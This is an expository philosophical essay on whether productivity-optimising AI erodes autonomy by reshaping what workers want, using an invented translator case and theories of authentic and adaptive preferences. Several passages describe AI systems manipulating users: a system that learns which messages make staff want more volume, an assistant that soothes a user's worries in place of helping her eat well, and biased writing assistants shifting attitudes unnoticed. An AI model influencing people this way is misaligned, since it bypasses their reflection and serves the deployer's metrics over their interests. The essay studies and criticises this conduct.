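# Human autonomy and preference shaping under AI systems that optimise productivity

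## The argument that optimising productivity could change what people want

Preference shaping is any change that a system causes in what people want, whether or not anyone intended it. Schools, advertisers and families all do it. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists now study it in artificial intelligence, because so many people write, work and make decisions with AI systems that adapt to them. One worry is that the systems firms adopt to raise output could also change what their users care about, how freely they choose and what they count as a good life. It is hard to say whether such changes would harm anyone.

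### Preferences, values and productivity

A preference is a ranking of one option above another that guides a person's choices, such as finishing early over checking a paragraph again. Economists usually infer preferences from what people choose, while philosophers and some social scientists ask people directly. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that both methods have known faults. People choose with limited time and ability to calculate, and their answers shift with the wording of the question.

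A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges many different situations. Someone who values craftsmanship, for example, applies that standard to a contract as well as a bookshelf. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides what people want into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, commitments about what sort of person to be, and abstract values. These layers can conflict. A tired translator may want to stop work, aim to meet the day's quota, think of herself as a careful stylist and value honesty towards the reader, all at the same time. An AI system could change one layer without changing the others, so saying only that AI "changed what she wants" leaves out which layer changed.

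Productivity is output per unit of time or cost, such as translated words per paid hour. To optimise is to pick the available option that does best on some measure. A productivity-optimising system is an AI system that people select, train or deploy to raise productivity. A developer may train a model with throughput as its reward, an agency may try five ordinary tools and keep the fastest, or a manager may attach quotas to a general-purpose assistant. In every case, somebody chooses the measure before optimising begins. *The Gravity of Optimization*, a 2026 essay, emphasises this point, arguing that optimisation can make rankings more consistent but cannot settle whether rankings should govern in the first place.

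### Output, approval and welfare

A system might raise output, approval or welfare, which are easy to confuse. Output is the work produced, such as pages, calls or closed tickets. Approval is what people express when they rate a system well, keep using it or say they like it. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person.

People can approve more often of AI conversations that may not serve their interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe signs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up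 more often than the baseline. The researchers suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to people's interests, or that people may have a robust wish to defer. In either case, a designer who trains on approval could end up with more of these conversations.

People can also approve of a product that fails by their own standards. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Separate readers judged the writers from the text alone, and AI assistance made the writers seem, among other things, more opinionated and more competent. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after the researchers pointed the distortions out.

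At work, the person who approves of a system is often not the person whose work it changes. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers about algorithmic management, meaning software that automates or supports a manager's tasks. About 60% said the tools had improved their decisions. Among managers who use the tools, 27% reported inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health, but the survey did not ask the workers themselves.

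Output is an even weaker guide to welfare. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that in an economy where AI does much of the cognitive work, output could grow while people lose agency, meaning and trust in one another. Ruan measures success by flourishing, which means living well as a whole and may include more than pleasure or getting what one wants. This is a conceptual argument about a possible future, and it does not imply that raising output must reduce welfare. A firm can turn the same productivity gain into shorter hours and more autonomy or into heavier workloads and weaker professional judgement (*Optimising for Flourishing*, 2026), and its output figure would be the same in either case.

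Preference shaping makes the gap between approval and welfare harder to detect. When people get what they want, that is normally some evidence that things are going well for them, but the evidence is weaker if a system helped to produce the wants. Kanwal and Tran argue that, in AI design generally, checking only whether people got what they say they want cannot distinguish a system that respects them from one that gains compliance by changing them.

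### The argument in five premises

The worry runs as follows.

1. Systems that firms select for output spread widely.
2. These systems change what people want, either because their objective rewards the change or as a side effect.
3. Much of that change bypasses people's own reflection.
4. Preferences that arise in this way have less authority, and lives that rest on them may be less free or less good.
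5. The change may be hard to reverse.

If all five hold, a society could become richer and its members could report being satisfied, even though they had lost something that neither output figures nor satisfaction surveys measure. The argument does not require anyone to intend harm, or a machine to be smarter than people.

There is good evidence for premise 1 on how widely firms use algorithmic management tools, but little on why they use them. In the OECD survey, 90% of managers in the United States said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. But the survey's definition includes simply collecting data about workers, and many of the tools contain no AI. Tools that evaluate staff, which come closest to a productivity score, were much rarer outside the United States, at 35% in the European countries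 and 11% in Japan. Surveys of workers also give lower figures. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* describes a survey of over 70,000 workers across the European Union, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2024 and 2025. About a quarter worked under systems that allocate tasks or assess performance automatically, and nearly a third used AI chatbots in their daily work. The most common uses of AI were writing and translation. Higher output is a likely reason for firms to buy the software, but that is an inference, because none of these figures covers motive.

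Premise 2 describes two routes, one through incentives and one through side effects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the incentive route with a thought experiment. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly but no longer worries about it. The side-effect route does not depend on such a training objective. Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour and preferences influence each other. People tend to like what they find easy, and they often form a habit before they come to enjoy it. A tool that makes one way of working effortless could therefore make people like it more.

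There is little doubt that people's values can change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot caused lasting shifts in participants' moral judgements. But that chatbot was designed to persuade, so the result leaves open whether a tool that only drafts and scores would do the same.

The most telling evidence for premise 3 comes from autocomplete. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested questions while an assistant offered suggestions that favoured one side. The participants' stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most of them noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them, and warning them before or after the task did not reduce the shift. The experiments are far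 removed from ordinary work, since they dealt with public issues such as the death penalty and voting by felons, and the researchers had biased the tool on purpose. Still, they help clarify the premise, which concerns changes that people cannot weigh up because they have not noticed them. It does not cover the effects of good arguments and open training, which also change what people want but work through reflection.

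The argument's moral force depends on premise 4, which no experiment could establish. A preference has "authority" if other people, and the person who has it, should take it seriously as a guide to what should happen. The obvious objection is that every preference has a history its owner did not choose. Kanwal and Tran accept that influence on preferences is natural and expected, and they cite Aristotle's view that moral education should train desire through habit. A defender of premise 4 must therefore say which histories weaken a preference's authority and why. Theories of autonomy, which means governing one's life by preferences and values that are one's own, disagree about this. The premise also combines two claims that can be true separately, since someone might drift into a better life without reflection or knowingly choose a worse one.

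Premise 5 makes the loss more serious because it implies that people could not easily undo it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future of strong growth and apparent prosperity in which economic activity becomes disconnected from human needs and preferences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the drift they posit as "effectively irreversible". The extreme case is value lock-in, in which one set of values persists for a very long time because it has become very hard to change. Both works are about institutions, but a change in one person's wants could also be hard to reverse, because once she has stopped wanting something, she has no motive to recover the want. Even if premise 5 is false, premises 1 to 4 would still describe a real loss for as long as it lasted.

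### Four versions of one case

In this invented case, Mara is a translator whose agency brings in an AI system that assigns jobs, drafts translations and scores staff by output. When the system arrives, she cares about careful sentences and will spend ten minutes on the rhythm of one, even though no client is likely to notice.

- Version A: Mara works faster and still cares about careful sentences.
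- Version B: Over a year of scores and defaults she stops caring about them. Nobody intended this, and she is content.
- Version C: The system has learned which messages make staff want volume, and it sends them to her.
- Version D: Mara asks the system to make her want volume.

The tension between speed and craft also exists outside the example. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) reports on software interface designers who hoped AI would make them more productive and more skilled, but found that these hopes conflicted with their autonomy, mastery and long-term worth as professionals.

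Version A is the comparison case. Output has risen and Mara's standards have not changed, so any objection to it must be about something else, perhaps pay or pace. Most people will find Version C the easiest to condemn, because the system shapes Mara's wants to benefit the agency and she has not agreed to it. Even then, the messages may not have been planned by anyone, since software that tests many messages and keeps those that raise output could produce the same result.

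Version B is hard because there is no manipulator to blame and no dissatisfied person to complain. Nothing has gone wrong by Mara's current standards, but something has by the standards she held a year ago, and it is unclear why the earlier ones should decide the matter. Carroll and colleagues raise the same question about Alice, who ends up endorsing what she would have found horrifying at the start. Sharma and colleagues' definition does not settle it either. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values or her actions do not fit them. If Mara's values have changed, her judgements and actions may fit the new ones perfectly. People also change over a year in any job, and few would call it a loss of freedom if a wise old editor had cured her of fussing over commas. Anyone who thinks version B is different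 has to point to how the change happened or to the worth of what she stopped caring about.

Mara asked for the change in version D, which makes it seem harmless, but her request may not be enough to justify it. She has a meta-preference, that is, a preference about which preferences to have or how they are formed, and the system is acting on it. People often act on meta-preferences, as when they take up running or try to like vegetables. Franklin and colleagues cite an account of autonomy that accepts learning and deliberate work on one's own character, but not manipulation or induced addiction. If a year of scores made Mara want to want volume, her consent may itself be a product of the system it is supposed to license. She may also have agreed to the result but not the method, for example if the system sends her the same messages as in version C. If she asks to stop next March, the agency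 has to decide which of her requests to honour. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, so a passing wish to be more ambitious may not be enough to justify dismantling a love of good prose.

People disagree about versions B and D because they disagree about what ultimately matters. Liberals give priority to people's freedom to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Perfectionists believe some activities and capacities make a life better whether or not anyone wants them, so they can count the loss of Mara's care for sentences against version B even though she does not miss it. Welfarists judge outcomes only by how well individuals' lives go for them, so they have to say what makes a life go well. If it is getting what one wants, Mara may be better off in version B than she was before the system arrived,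 though partly because she now wants what the system rewards.

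## When a preference is a person's own

Under Premise 4, a preference has less authority when it arose in a way that bypassed the person's reflection. Applying this to Mara requires a test for whether her new taste for volume is her own. Philosophers have proposed several tests, which lead to different conclusions about her.

Most of them begin from two requirements, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). An autonomous person must be competent, which means she can reason, control herself and avoid systematic self-deception. Her desires and values must also be authentic, meaning her own. Mara seems competent in all four versions, so the dispute about her is mainly over authenticity. The entry also separates autonomy, which concerns whether people's desires are their own, from freedom, which concerns whether they can act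 on those desires.

### Frankfurt's test: endorsement

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed the most influential test in a 1971 article on free will, and later writers applied it to autonomy. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a particular desire. When a person also wants that desire to move her to act, she has a second-order volition. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate a second-order desire without a second-order volition through Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug, so that he can understand them, but has no wish to take it.

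Frankfurt's best-known examples are three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he gives in, he feels that a force other than his own has moved him. The willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. Frankfurt says this addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though the craving would have made him take it anyway. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on.

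In its developed form, the test counts a preference as a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to move her to act and it fits reasonably well with the rest of her mind. This explains how people can do what they most want to do and still feel controlled. But it is unclear why her second-order desire, the desire to be moved by the preference, should settle whether the preference is her own. If that desire needs endorsing too, there must be a third-order desire behind it, and so on without end. If it does not, defenders of the test have to explain why.

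The manipulation objection illustrates this problem with a hypnotist who implants both a desire and the endorsement of it. Cyr's *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists* reproduces a longer version by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth is an exceptionally kind woman. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people and spent years hardening himself against guilt. Beth wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she acts on it. When she kills, her mind has the same structure as Chuck's, so Frankfurt's test cannot distinguish them, even though only Chuck seems responsible for what he does.

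Frankfurt accepted this result. He wrote that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, she is responsible for what she does with it, just as she would be if natural forces had caused the change. Cyr defends part of this view. He argues that a person's present psychology settles whether she is responsible at all, but that her history affects how responsible she is. This matters for Beth because she had no control over acquiring her character. Responsibility differs from autonomy, since people may have to answer for desires that are not fully their own. But the idea of degrees also applies to autonomy, so a preference could be partly Mara's own.

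### Christman's test: history

John Christman, another American philosopher, looks at how the desire arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* gives two versions of his condition. In 1991 he held that a desire is authentic if and only if the person did not resist its development when attending to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. In 2009 he held that a desire is authentic if and only if she would not be alienated from it if she reflected critically on how it developed. Being alienated from a desire here means judging it negatively or having a negative emotional reaction to it.

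Christman's later version sets a weaker condition than Frankfurt's. Mara need not be wholehearted about a desire, as long as reflecting on its history does not turn her against it. Beth's case is still a difficulty. If someone told her on the day of the killing what the psychologists had done, she might thank them, because she would be judging with Chuck's values. Christman also requires the reflection to be free of distorting factors, and his account depends almost entirely on that requirement to show that Beth's desire is not her own.

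Paul Benson, a critic of Christman, describes a more ordinary case that raises the same problem. An eighteen-year-old student excels at her studies and has many friends, but she regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and she spends a great deal of time and money on her appearance. Benson argues that she would not have resisted the process that shaped her concern with appearance even if she had been aware of it, because the norms are so deeply ingrained. She therefore passes Christman's original test, although many readers feel that something has gone wrong with her autonomy.

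### Relational and substantive tests

Cases like the student's have led many feminist philosophers to add conditions beyond a person's own reflection. These philosophers treat people as socially embedded and ask how oppressive conditions damage autonomy, so their theories are called relational. In the encyclopedia's entry on feminist perspectives, Stoljar distinguishes procedural theories, which concern only how a person arrives at her preferences, from substantive ones, which build in some values.

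The strongest substantive theories restrict what an autonomous person can want. Their standard example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who wears what her husband likes, moves house for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. She seems wholehearted, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Strong substantive theories still deny that she is autonomous, because they hold that nobody can autonomously prefer subservience. In earlier work, Stoljar argued for a related requirement that an autonomous person be able to recognise certain basic values, such as her own equal moral standing.

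Other theories base autonomy on a person's position rather than the content of her preferences. Marina Oshana holds that autonomy requires actual power and authority over the choices that matter to the direction of one's life, which a slave lacks whatever he thinks or wants. Catriona Mackenzie holds that a person must regard herself as able and authorised to speak for herself, and that she can sustain this attitude only if other people recognise her authority to do so.

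These conditions also face difficult cases. Some runaway slaves trusted their own judgement even though everyone with power over them denied that they had any. Uma Narayan describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that these practices limit their education and mobility, but value the modesty and standing they signify. A theory that denies these women's autonomy includes a judgement about how people should live, and it may encourage outsiders to overrule them.

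### Where the verdicts on Mara split

| Test | Version B: gradual drift | Version C: targeted messages | Version D: her own request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Hers, if she endorses it | Hers, if she endorses it | Hers |
| Christman | Depends on which wording applies | Probably not hers | Hers, unless the method repels her |
| Oshana and Mackenzie | Depends on her standing at work | Depends on her standing at work | Depends on her standing at work |

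Even on Frankfurt's account, Mara's contentment in version B does not show that the preference is her own. She may never have asked herself whether she wants speed to guide her, in which case Frankfurt would call her a "wanton" in this respect. If someone raises the question and she is glad of the change, he would count the preference as hers.

Christman's two formulations seem to give different answers about Mara. On a natural reading, the 1991 version depends on whether she would have resisted the change while it was under way. A few months in, when she still loved a careful sentence, she probably would have. The 2009 version depends on how she sees the change now, and she may look back on her year of scores and defaults with indifference. The test therefore does not resolve the conflict between her earlier and later standards.

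Christman and Frankfurt clearly disagree about version C. Most people would resent learning that software had picked its messages because those messages worked on them. Frankfurt's test doesn't take this resentment into account, so it cannot distinguish C from B. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes two families of views about what goes wrong in cases like Beth's. On bypassing views, the problem is that the change went around the person's own capacities for controlling her mental life, while on manipulator-focused views, it is that another agent was involved. Manipulator-focused views imply that version B is harmless, and that version C may be too if nobody planned the messages. The bypassing view seems more plausible for Mara, because it would be odd if her ownership of a preference depended on whether a manager had read the messages before they went out.

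Version D passes Frankfurt's test, since Mara's request expresses a second-order volition. If she changes her mind in March but the want persists, she becomes like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Oshana and Mackenzie would also ask why she made the request. A translator who has to meet her targets to keep her job may ask to like them because she has no power to change them. By Oshana's and Mackenzie's tests, Mara could have lost autonomy even in version A, where her preferences have not changed, if she cannot refuse a job or dispute a score.

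### Being at home in a life and having a say in it

Some of this disagreement may arise because "autonomy" names two different concerns. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calls them non-alienation and sovereignty. Non-alienation is a matter of fit between a person's life and her own deep commitments. Sovereignty is a matter of who decides. (Christman's test also speaks of alienation, but he applies it to the history of a single desire.)

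The two concerns differ over hypothetical consent, meaning what someone would have agreed to if asked. Suppose the agency defends version B by saying that Mara would have accepted the change. That is relevant to non-alienation, because it suggests that the change fits what she cares about. For sovereignty, however, it is no substitute for asking her, particularly when asking would have been easy. A doctor whose patient is unconscious has a much better excuse for not asking.

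In version B, Mara may be at home in her working life without having had any say in what happened to her. In version D she had a say, but she may have used it against something she cares about more deeply. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) assumes that a life is better, other things being equal, when the person's own values and choices shape it. Mara's choices may not have shaped her life in version B, and her values may not have shaped it in version D, so fixing one problem would not fix the other.

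### How AI enters

The philosopher Carina Prunkl uses a similar division to sort warnings about AI and autonomy. The internal dimension, which Prunkl calls authenticity, concerns whether people's beliefs, values and motives are their own. The external dimension, agency, concerns whether people can act on these and have meaningful options.

One of Prunkl's examples involves two self-driving cars on a narrow lane. Adam, a nervous passenger in the front car, keeps braking, except when the car behind is very close. The rear car's objective is to arrive quickly, and it learns to tailgate him. Adam still wants to slow down but no longer dares to, so the damage is to the external dimension of his autonomy. An experiment on Facebook concerns the internal dimension. Researchers showed some users mostly negative posts and found that those users then posted more negative things.

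The division matters because the remedies differ. Many policy guidelines ask that humans keep control over which decisions they delegate to AI. That protects agency, but it would do little for Mara in version C, whose wants might have been changed even if she controlled every click. Prunkl also distinguishes between harm caused by how people use a system as a tool and harm caused by the means a system finds for reaching its objective, as with the tailgating car. Rules about use are suited to a manager who writes manipulative messages, but if automatic testing produced the messages, the developers would need technical safeguards as well. Prunkl acknowledges that most real cases are a mix of the two.

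Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, narrow the question to people who use AI to support skilled decisions. They define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular area of skill. Mara could keep her autonomy as a parent and a voter while losing it as a translator. Like general autonomy, domain-specific autonomy has two parts: skilled competence and the ability to form authentic values within the domain.

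Competence suffers when people cannot tell that a system is failing. A radiologist can see when a patient breathes during a scan and will pause it, but Mara has no comparable cue when a mistranslation reads fluently. Her skill may also fade if she only corrects drafts. Buijsman and colleagues think some loss of skill may be worthwhile, as when a programmer gets worse at unaided coding but produces better programs with help.

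Changes in values worry them more than lost skills, because removing the system may bring a skill back, whereas someone whose values have changed may resist changing them again. As a minimal condition, they propose that a person must in principle be able to notice a shift in her values, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her central commitments. Version B may satisfy this, since Mara could compare this year's translations with last year's, though she might never do so. They therefore recommend deliberate friction, meaning small interruptions that prompt people to reflect. To protect skill, they also suggest giving people and machines separate tasks. In one breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, so the radiologist kept practising the whole skill. Mara could similarly translate a passage before looking at the machine's version.

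Their evidence is stronger for changes in competence than for changes in values. In one study they cite, people who had classified medical images with a biased system kept making its errors when they later worked without it. But the participants did only one unaided task, and repeating an error doesn't show that their values changed. Their claim that small shifts accumulate into new professional values is, as they acknowledge, a postulate.

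### The objection that upbringing shapes preferences too

Frankfurt's defence of his test supports an objection to premise 4, that nobody chooses the history of her preferences. Mara's love of careful sentences presumably came from parents, teachers and books. If they and the old editor could shape her taste without reducing her autonomy, it is not clear why a scoring system could not do the same.

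Much of this is right. Some critics of liberalism go further and argue that people cannot step outside the culture that made them, since even the language they reflect in is a social product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people are autonomous if they can examine their commitments piece by piece and change those from which they are deeply alienated. Someone who feels at home in her native language is no less autonomous for not having chosen it. So Mara's preference can't be at fault merely because it has an outside cause. Anyone who thinks that AI poses a special problem has to show that it influences people differently from the way parents and editors do.

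The system's influence might be more covert than that of parents. In an experiment that Buijsman and colleagues discuss, people wrote about social media with the help of a biased assistant. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted it. But children also don't notice how they pick up their parents' tastes, and noticing an influence doesn't reliably prevent it, since warnings failed to reduce the shift in the autocomplete experiments described earlier. Covertness matters mainly because it prevents the kind of reflection that Christman's test requires. Children usually discover in time that other families live differently, whereas Mara may never find out which messages the system sent only to her, or why.

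The scale of AI's influence is a weaker reply, because schools and television also reach millions of people. Mara's preference doesn't become less her own because ten thousand other translators have acquired it too. But scale can remove the contrast that would have made her think. If a few colleagues still fussed over rhythm, she might notice that she had stopped. Buijsman and colleagues have a related worry that, because ChatGPT's answers tend to fit American norms, users elsewhere are more likely to absorb values that conflict with their own.

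Personalisation can support or undermine autonomy. A good teacher adapts to each pupil, and Buijsman and colleagues want AI systems to adapt to each user's values so that users do not have to adapt to the system's. The problem in version C is that the tailoring is meant to raise Mara's output. The system fits its messages to her weak points and treats her values only as obstacles or means to that end.

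The most promising remaining test is whether the influence responds to reasons. Mara can ask the old editor why the commas do not matter, and if she shows him that a client misread a sentence, he may change his mind. The system in version C keeps whatever messages raise output, whether they are true or false. An AI assistant that showed Mara that readers preferred her plainer drafts would pass this test, while a human flatterer would fail it, so AI adds no new kind of wrong. It may, however, make an old one cheap enough for an ordinary translation agency to influence each of its employees separately, all year.

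The test would be too strict if it required every preference to begin with a reason, because people rarely come to love anything through argument. Mara probably learned to care about rhythm by imitating writers she admired. It is more reasonable to require that the influence, or at least the person's attachment to its result, would give way if they found a good reason against it.

Version B is still hard to classify. Mara can learn from a score that the agency rewards volume, which is a good reason to work faster but no reason to think that the rhythm of a sentence doesn't matter. She may have stopped caring about rhythm because she came to see her old fussiness as vanity. In that case she was responding to a reason, and the editor could equally have brought about the change. But if she stopped because caring had become tiring and nobody rewarded it, she wasn't responding to any reason.

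## Preferences that adapt to what is available

If Mara stopped caring about rhythm because caring had become tiring and nobody rewarded it, she resembles the fox in the fable who cannot reach a bunch of grapes, declares them sour and no longer wants them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster called the fox's new preference adaptive because it had shifted to fit the available options.

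Elster criticised the version of utilitarianism that judges policies by how far people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if somebody fences off the vineyard, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his preference is a poor justification for the fence. If everyone's wants adjusted to whatever they got, every policy would satisfy them equally, and the measure would be useless for choosing between policies.

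### Adapting unawares and adapting on purpose

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster had in mind an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He contrasted it with character planning, in which a person knows what she cannot have and deliberately trains herself to want what she can. He thought character planning was compatible with autonomy. The two also tend to look different from outside, because people who adapt unconsciously usually belittle the option they lost, often more than they need to, while planners usually learn to value the remaining options more. Mara would fit the first pattern if she began to call careful stylists vain, and the second if she came to enjoy the skill in a quick, plain draft.

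Many apparent examples of adaptive preferences involve no change in what the person prefers. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) describes a teenager whose first choice is to compose music, followed by philosophy and then law. She discovers that she has too little talent to compose. If she takes up philosophy while still wishing she could have composed, she has settled for second best without changing her ranking. Her preference is adaptive only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, even supposing she had the talent. Enoch also excludes cases where someone gives up an option because it is too hard to get. A fox who learns that reaching the grapes would take an exhausting climb can sensibly give up without thinking any less of them.

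Mara could always write careful sentences, but spending ten minutes on rhythm lowered her score. If she would still spend the ten minutes on an afternoon when nobody was scoring, she has only responded to the incentive and is really in version A. In version B, she wouldn't bother even then. This isn't quite sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they can't have, because careful sentences were still available to her. But it raises the same difficulty, because her taste changed in response to her incentives and not to anything she had learned about sentences.

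### Why satisfaction can hide deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use the idea more broadly than Elster did. They argue that people who have been poor or subordinate for a long time may lower their hopes to match, and so report being more satisfied than their circumstances warrant. Nussbaum gives the example of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she took this to be how things were. She might have reported nothing wrong in a job satisfaction survey. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that assessments of people's lives should consider what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are.

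The argument is most convincing when the deprivation is clear on other grounds, as it is with unequal pay. Mara's case is harder because she could be content whether the agency improved her work or lowered her expectations. But anyone who distrusts her contentment still has to say what she now lacks. Acquiescence is also easy to mistake for adaptation. Jayamma may have wanted equal pay all along but judged that protest was useless, in which case her preferences had not adapted.

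### Colburn: the explanation has to stay hidden

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation threatens autonomy but thinks Elster never explained why. The reason can't be that the process is unconscious, since people don't consciously cultivate their desire for food or sleep either. It also isn't enough to say that people who deliberately shape their desires are guided by higher-order desires, because those may have adapted too. In an example Colburn borrows from Marilyn Friedman, a wife brought up to be obedient wants to have only obedient desires, so she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes.

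Colburn's own argument has three premises:

1. Autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision.
2. A person has not decided for herself if the influence on her was covert, meaning that it explains her commitment only as long as she is unaware of it.
3. Adaptive preferences always have covert explanations.

He illustrates the second premise with a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. In the interval people want ice cream, and they think they want it for its own virtues. If someone tells them about the advertisements, they may still want it, but they have to explain the desire differently. Either they have some other reason for wanting it, such as the taste, or they come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

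The third premise is the most doubtful. It fits the fox, who can't keep believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that he believes it only because they are out of reach. But some people adapt without deceiving themselves. A man may cheerfully admit that he came to love his home town because he could never afford to leave it. Colburn can reply that this isn't adaptation in Elster's sense, but then his theory covers fewer of the cases that worry people.

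In version B, the result depends on what Mara has been telling herself. Suppose the agency shows her a chart of how her revisions dwindled after scoring began. If she has been saying that readers never notice rhythm, she may see that she started to believe this in the month when attending to rhythm began to lower her score. Unless she then found real evidence about readers, she would have to admit that her new taste is a habit she picked up under pressure. The habit might survive the discovery, but it would no longer count as her considered view of good prose. If she instead says that of course she stopped, because nobody was paying for it, the explanation was never hidden and Colburn has no objection. The agency could not tell these two cases apart from her output or her contentment.

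Colburn's account is more lenient towards version D, in which Mara asks the system to make her want volume. He allows that someone who has failed to change her own character might hand herself over to an expert in covert persuasion, and that this still counts as character planning because her decision to do so was open. He also mentions David Zimmerman's worry that people with drastically reduced options may consciously eliminate their desires merely to avoid unhappiness. That worry would apply to Mara if she asked only because she had no power over her targets, as Oshana and Mackenzie might suspect.

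### Enoch: an injustice in the history

Enoch also finds something irrational in adaptation. A good reason to prefer philosophy to music has to be about philosophy or music. The fact that wanting to compose will make the teenager miserable is only a reason to get rid of the desire. Enoch compares this reason to an offer of money for believing that the number of stars is even. The offer might make the belief worth acquiring, but it is no evidence about the stars. If Mara stops caring because caring is tiring, she has this kind of reason. But in Enoch's view, her preference is no less her own for that. Adapting in this way can be wise, and for some people living under oppression it may be a way to survive.

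Enoch argues that an injustice undermines autonomy when it helps to shape a preference. His main example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may endorse this wholeheartedly, and so pass Frankfurt's test. For Enoch, the problem is that a social order that violates her rights produced her preference, so if she acts on it, she lives a life that her oppressors have shaped. The content of the preference isn't the problem, because a woman under no such pressure might make the same sacrifice out of love.

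He qualifies the criterion by requiring that the injustice be done to the person herself and that it shape the preference in the right way. Someone whose kidnapper locked him in a room with a piano may come to love playing, and that love is his own because the injustice had little to do with why he loves it. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. A person can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

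In version B, the criterion requires that somebody or something violated Mara's rights, though no single person has to be responsible, just as patriarchal norms need no single author. For example, the agency may have imposed the scores in breach of her contract, and fear of them may have worn down her standards. But if the agency did only what an employer may fairly do, there is no injustice. Enoch allows that a preference may have no autonomy deficit at all when there is neither injustice nor inner conflict. Critics of the agency can't reply that changing what Mara wants is itself the injustice, because Enoch rules this out as circular. They have to identify the wrong independently of the loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain.

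This implies that two translators' preferences could drift in the same way, for the same psychological reasons, but only the one whose contract the agency had broken would have lost any autonomy. That seems right if the complaint is about mistreatment, but not if the complaint is that Mara lost a value without ever considering whether to give it up.

### Pettigrew's objections and his alternative

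Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers a counterexample to Enoch. A gay man in a violently homophobic society values solving his problems by himself. He can't end the oppression alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to prefer acting with others, even if he could succeed alone. His preference adapted to a limit that injustice placed on him, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous. Enoch might answer that the man's case is like the pianist's, and that working with his allies gave him the new preference. But the oppression seems far more central to the man's story than the kidnapping does to the pianist's, and Enoch admits that he has no general rule for telling the two kinds of history apart.

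Pettigrew also suspects Enoch's criterion is circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and in which both come to want, within reason, the roles they get. Whether the society is unjust depends partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences and whether those preferences should count. But on Enoch's criterion, whether they should count depends on whether the society is unjust, so there may be no fact of the matter about either. An agency that teaches its staff to like a high volume of work and then provides it would raise the same problem. Enoch can avoid the problem where the injustice is obvious on other grounds, such as withheld wages, but version B contains no such obvious injustice.

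Pettigrew proposes his own criterion in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a short essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He argues that preferences formed under unjust social pressure should be judged by whether the mechanism that formed them leaves people room to make up their own minds and resources to do so, such as access to other ways of thinking. Threats of punishment leave little room. A society that teaches from every side that only productive lives have value may leave people room but few resources.

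Pettigrew's contrasting case is Holt, who never wanted children and has one only because of pressure from a partner and an unjust society. Looking after the child requires close attention, and Holt comes to see play that once seemed dull as a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew argues that Holt's later wish for a second child is effective grounds for consent because it came from attending to parenthood itself.

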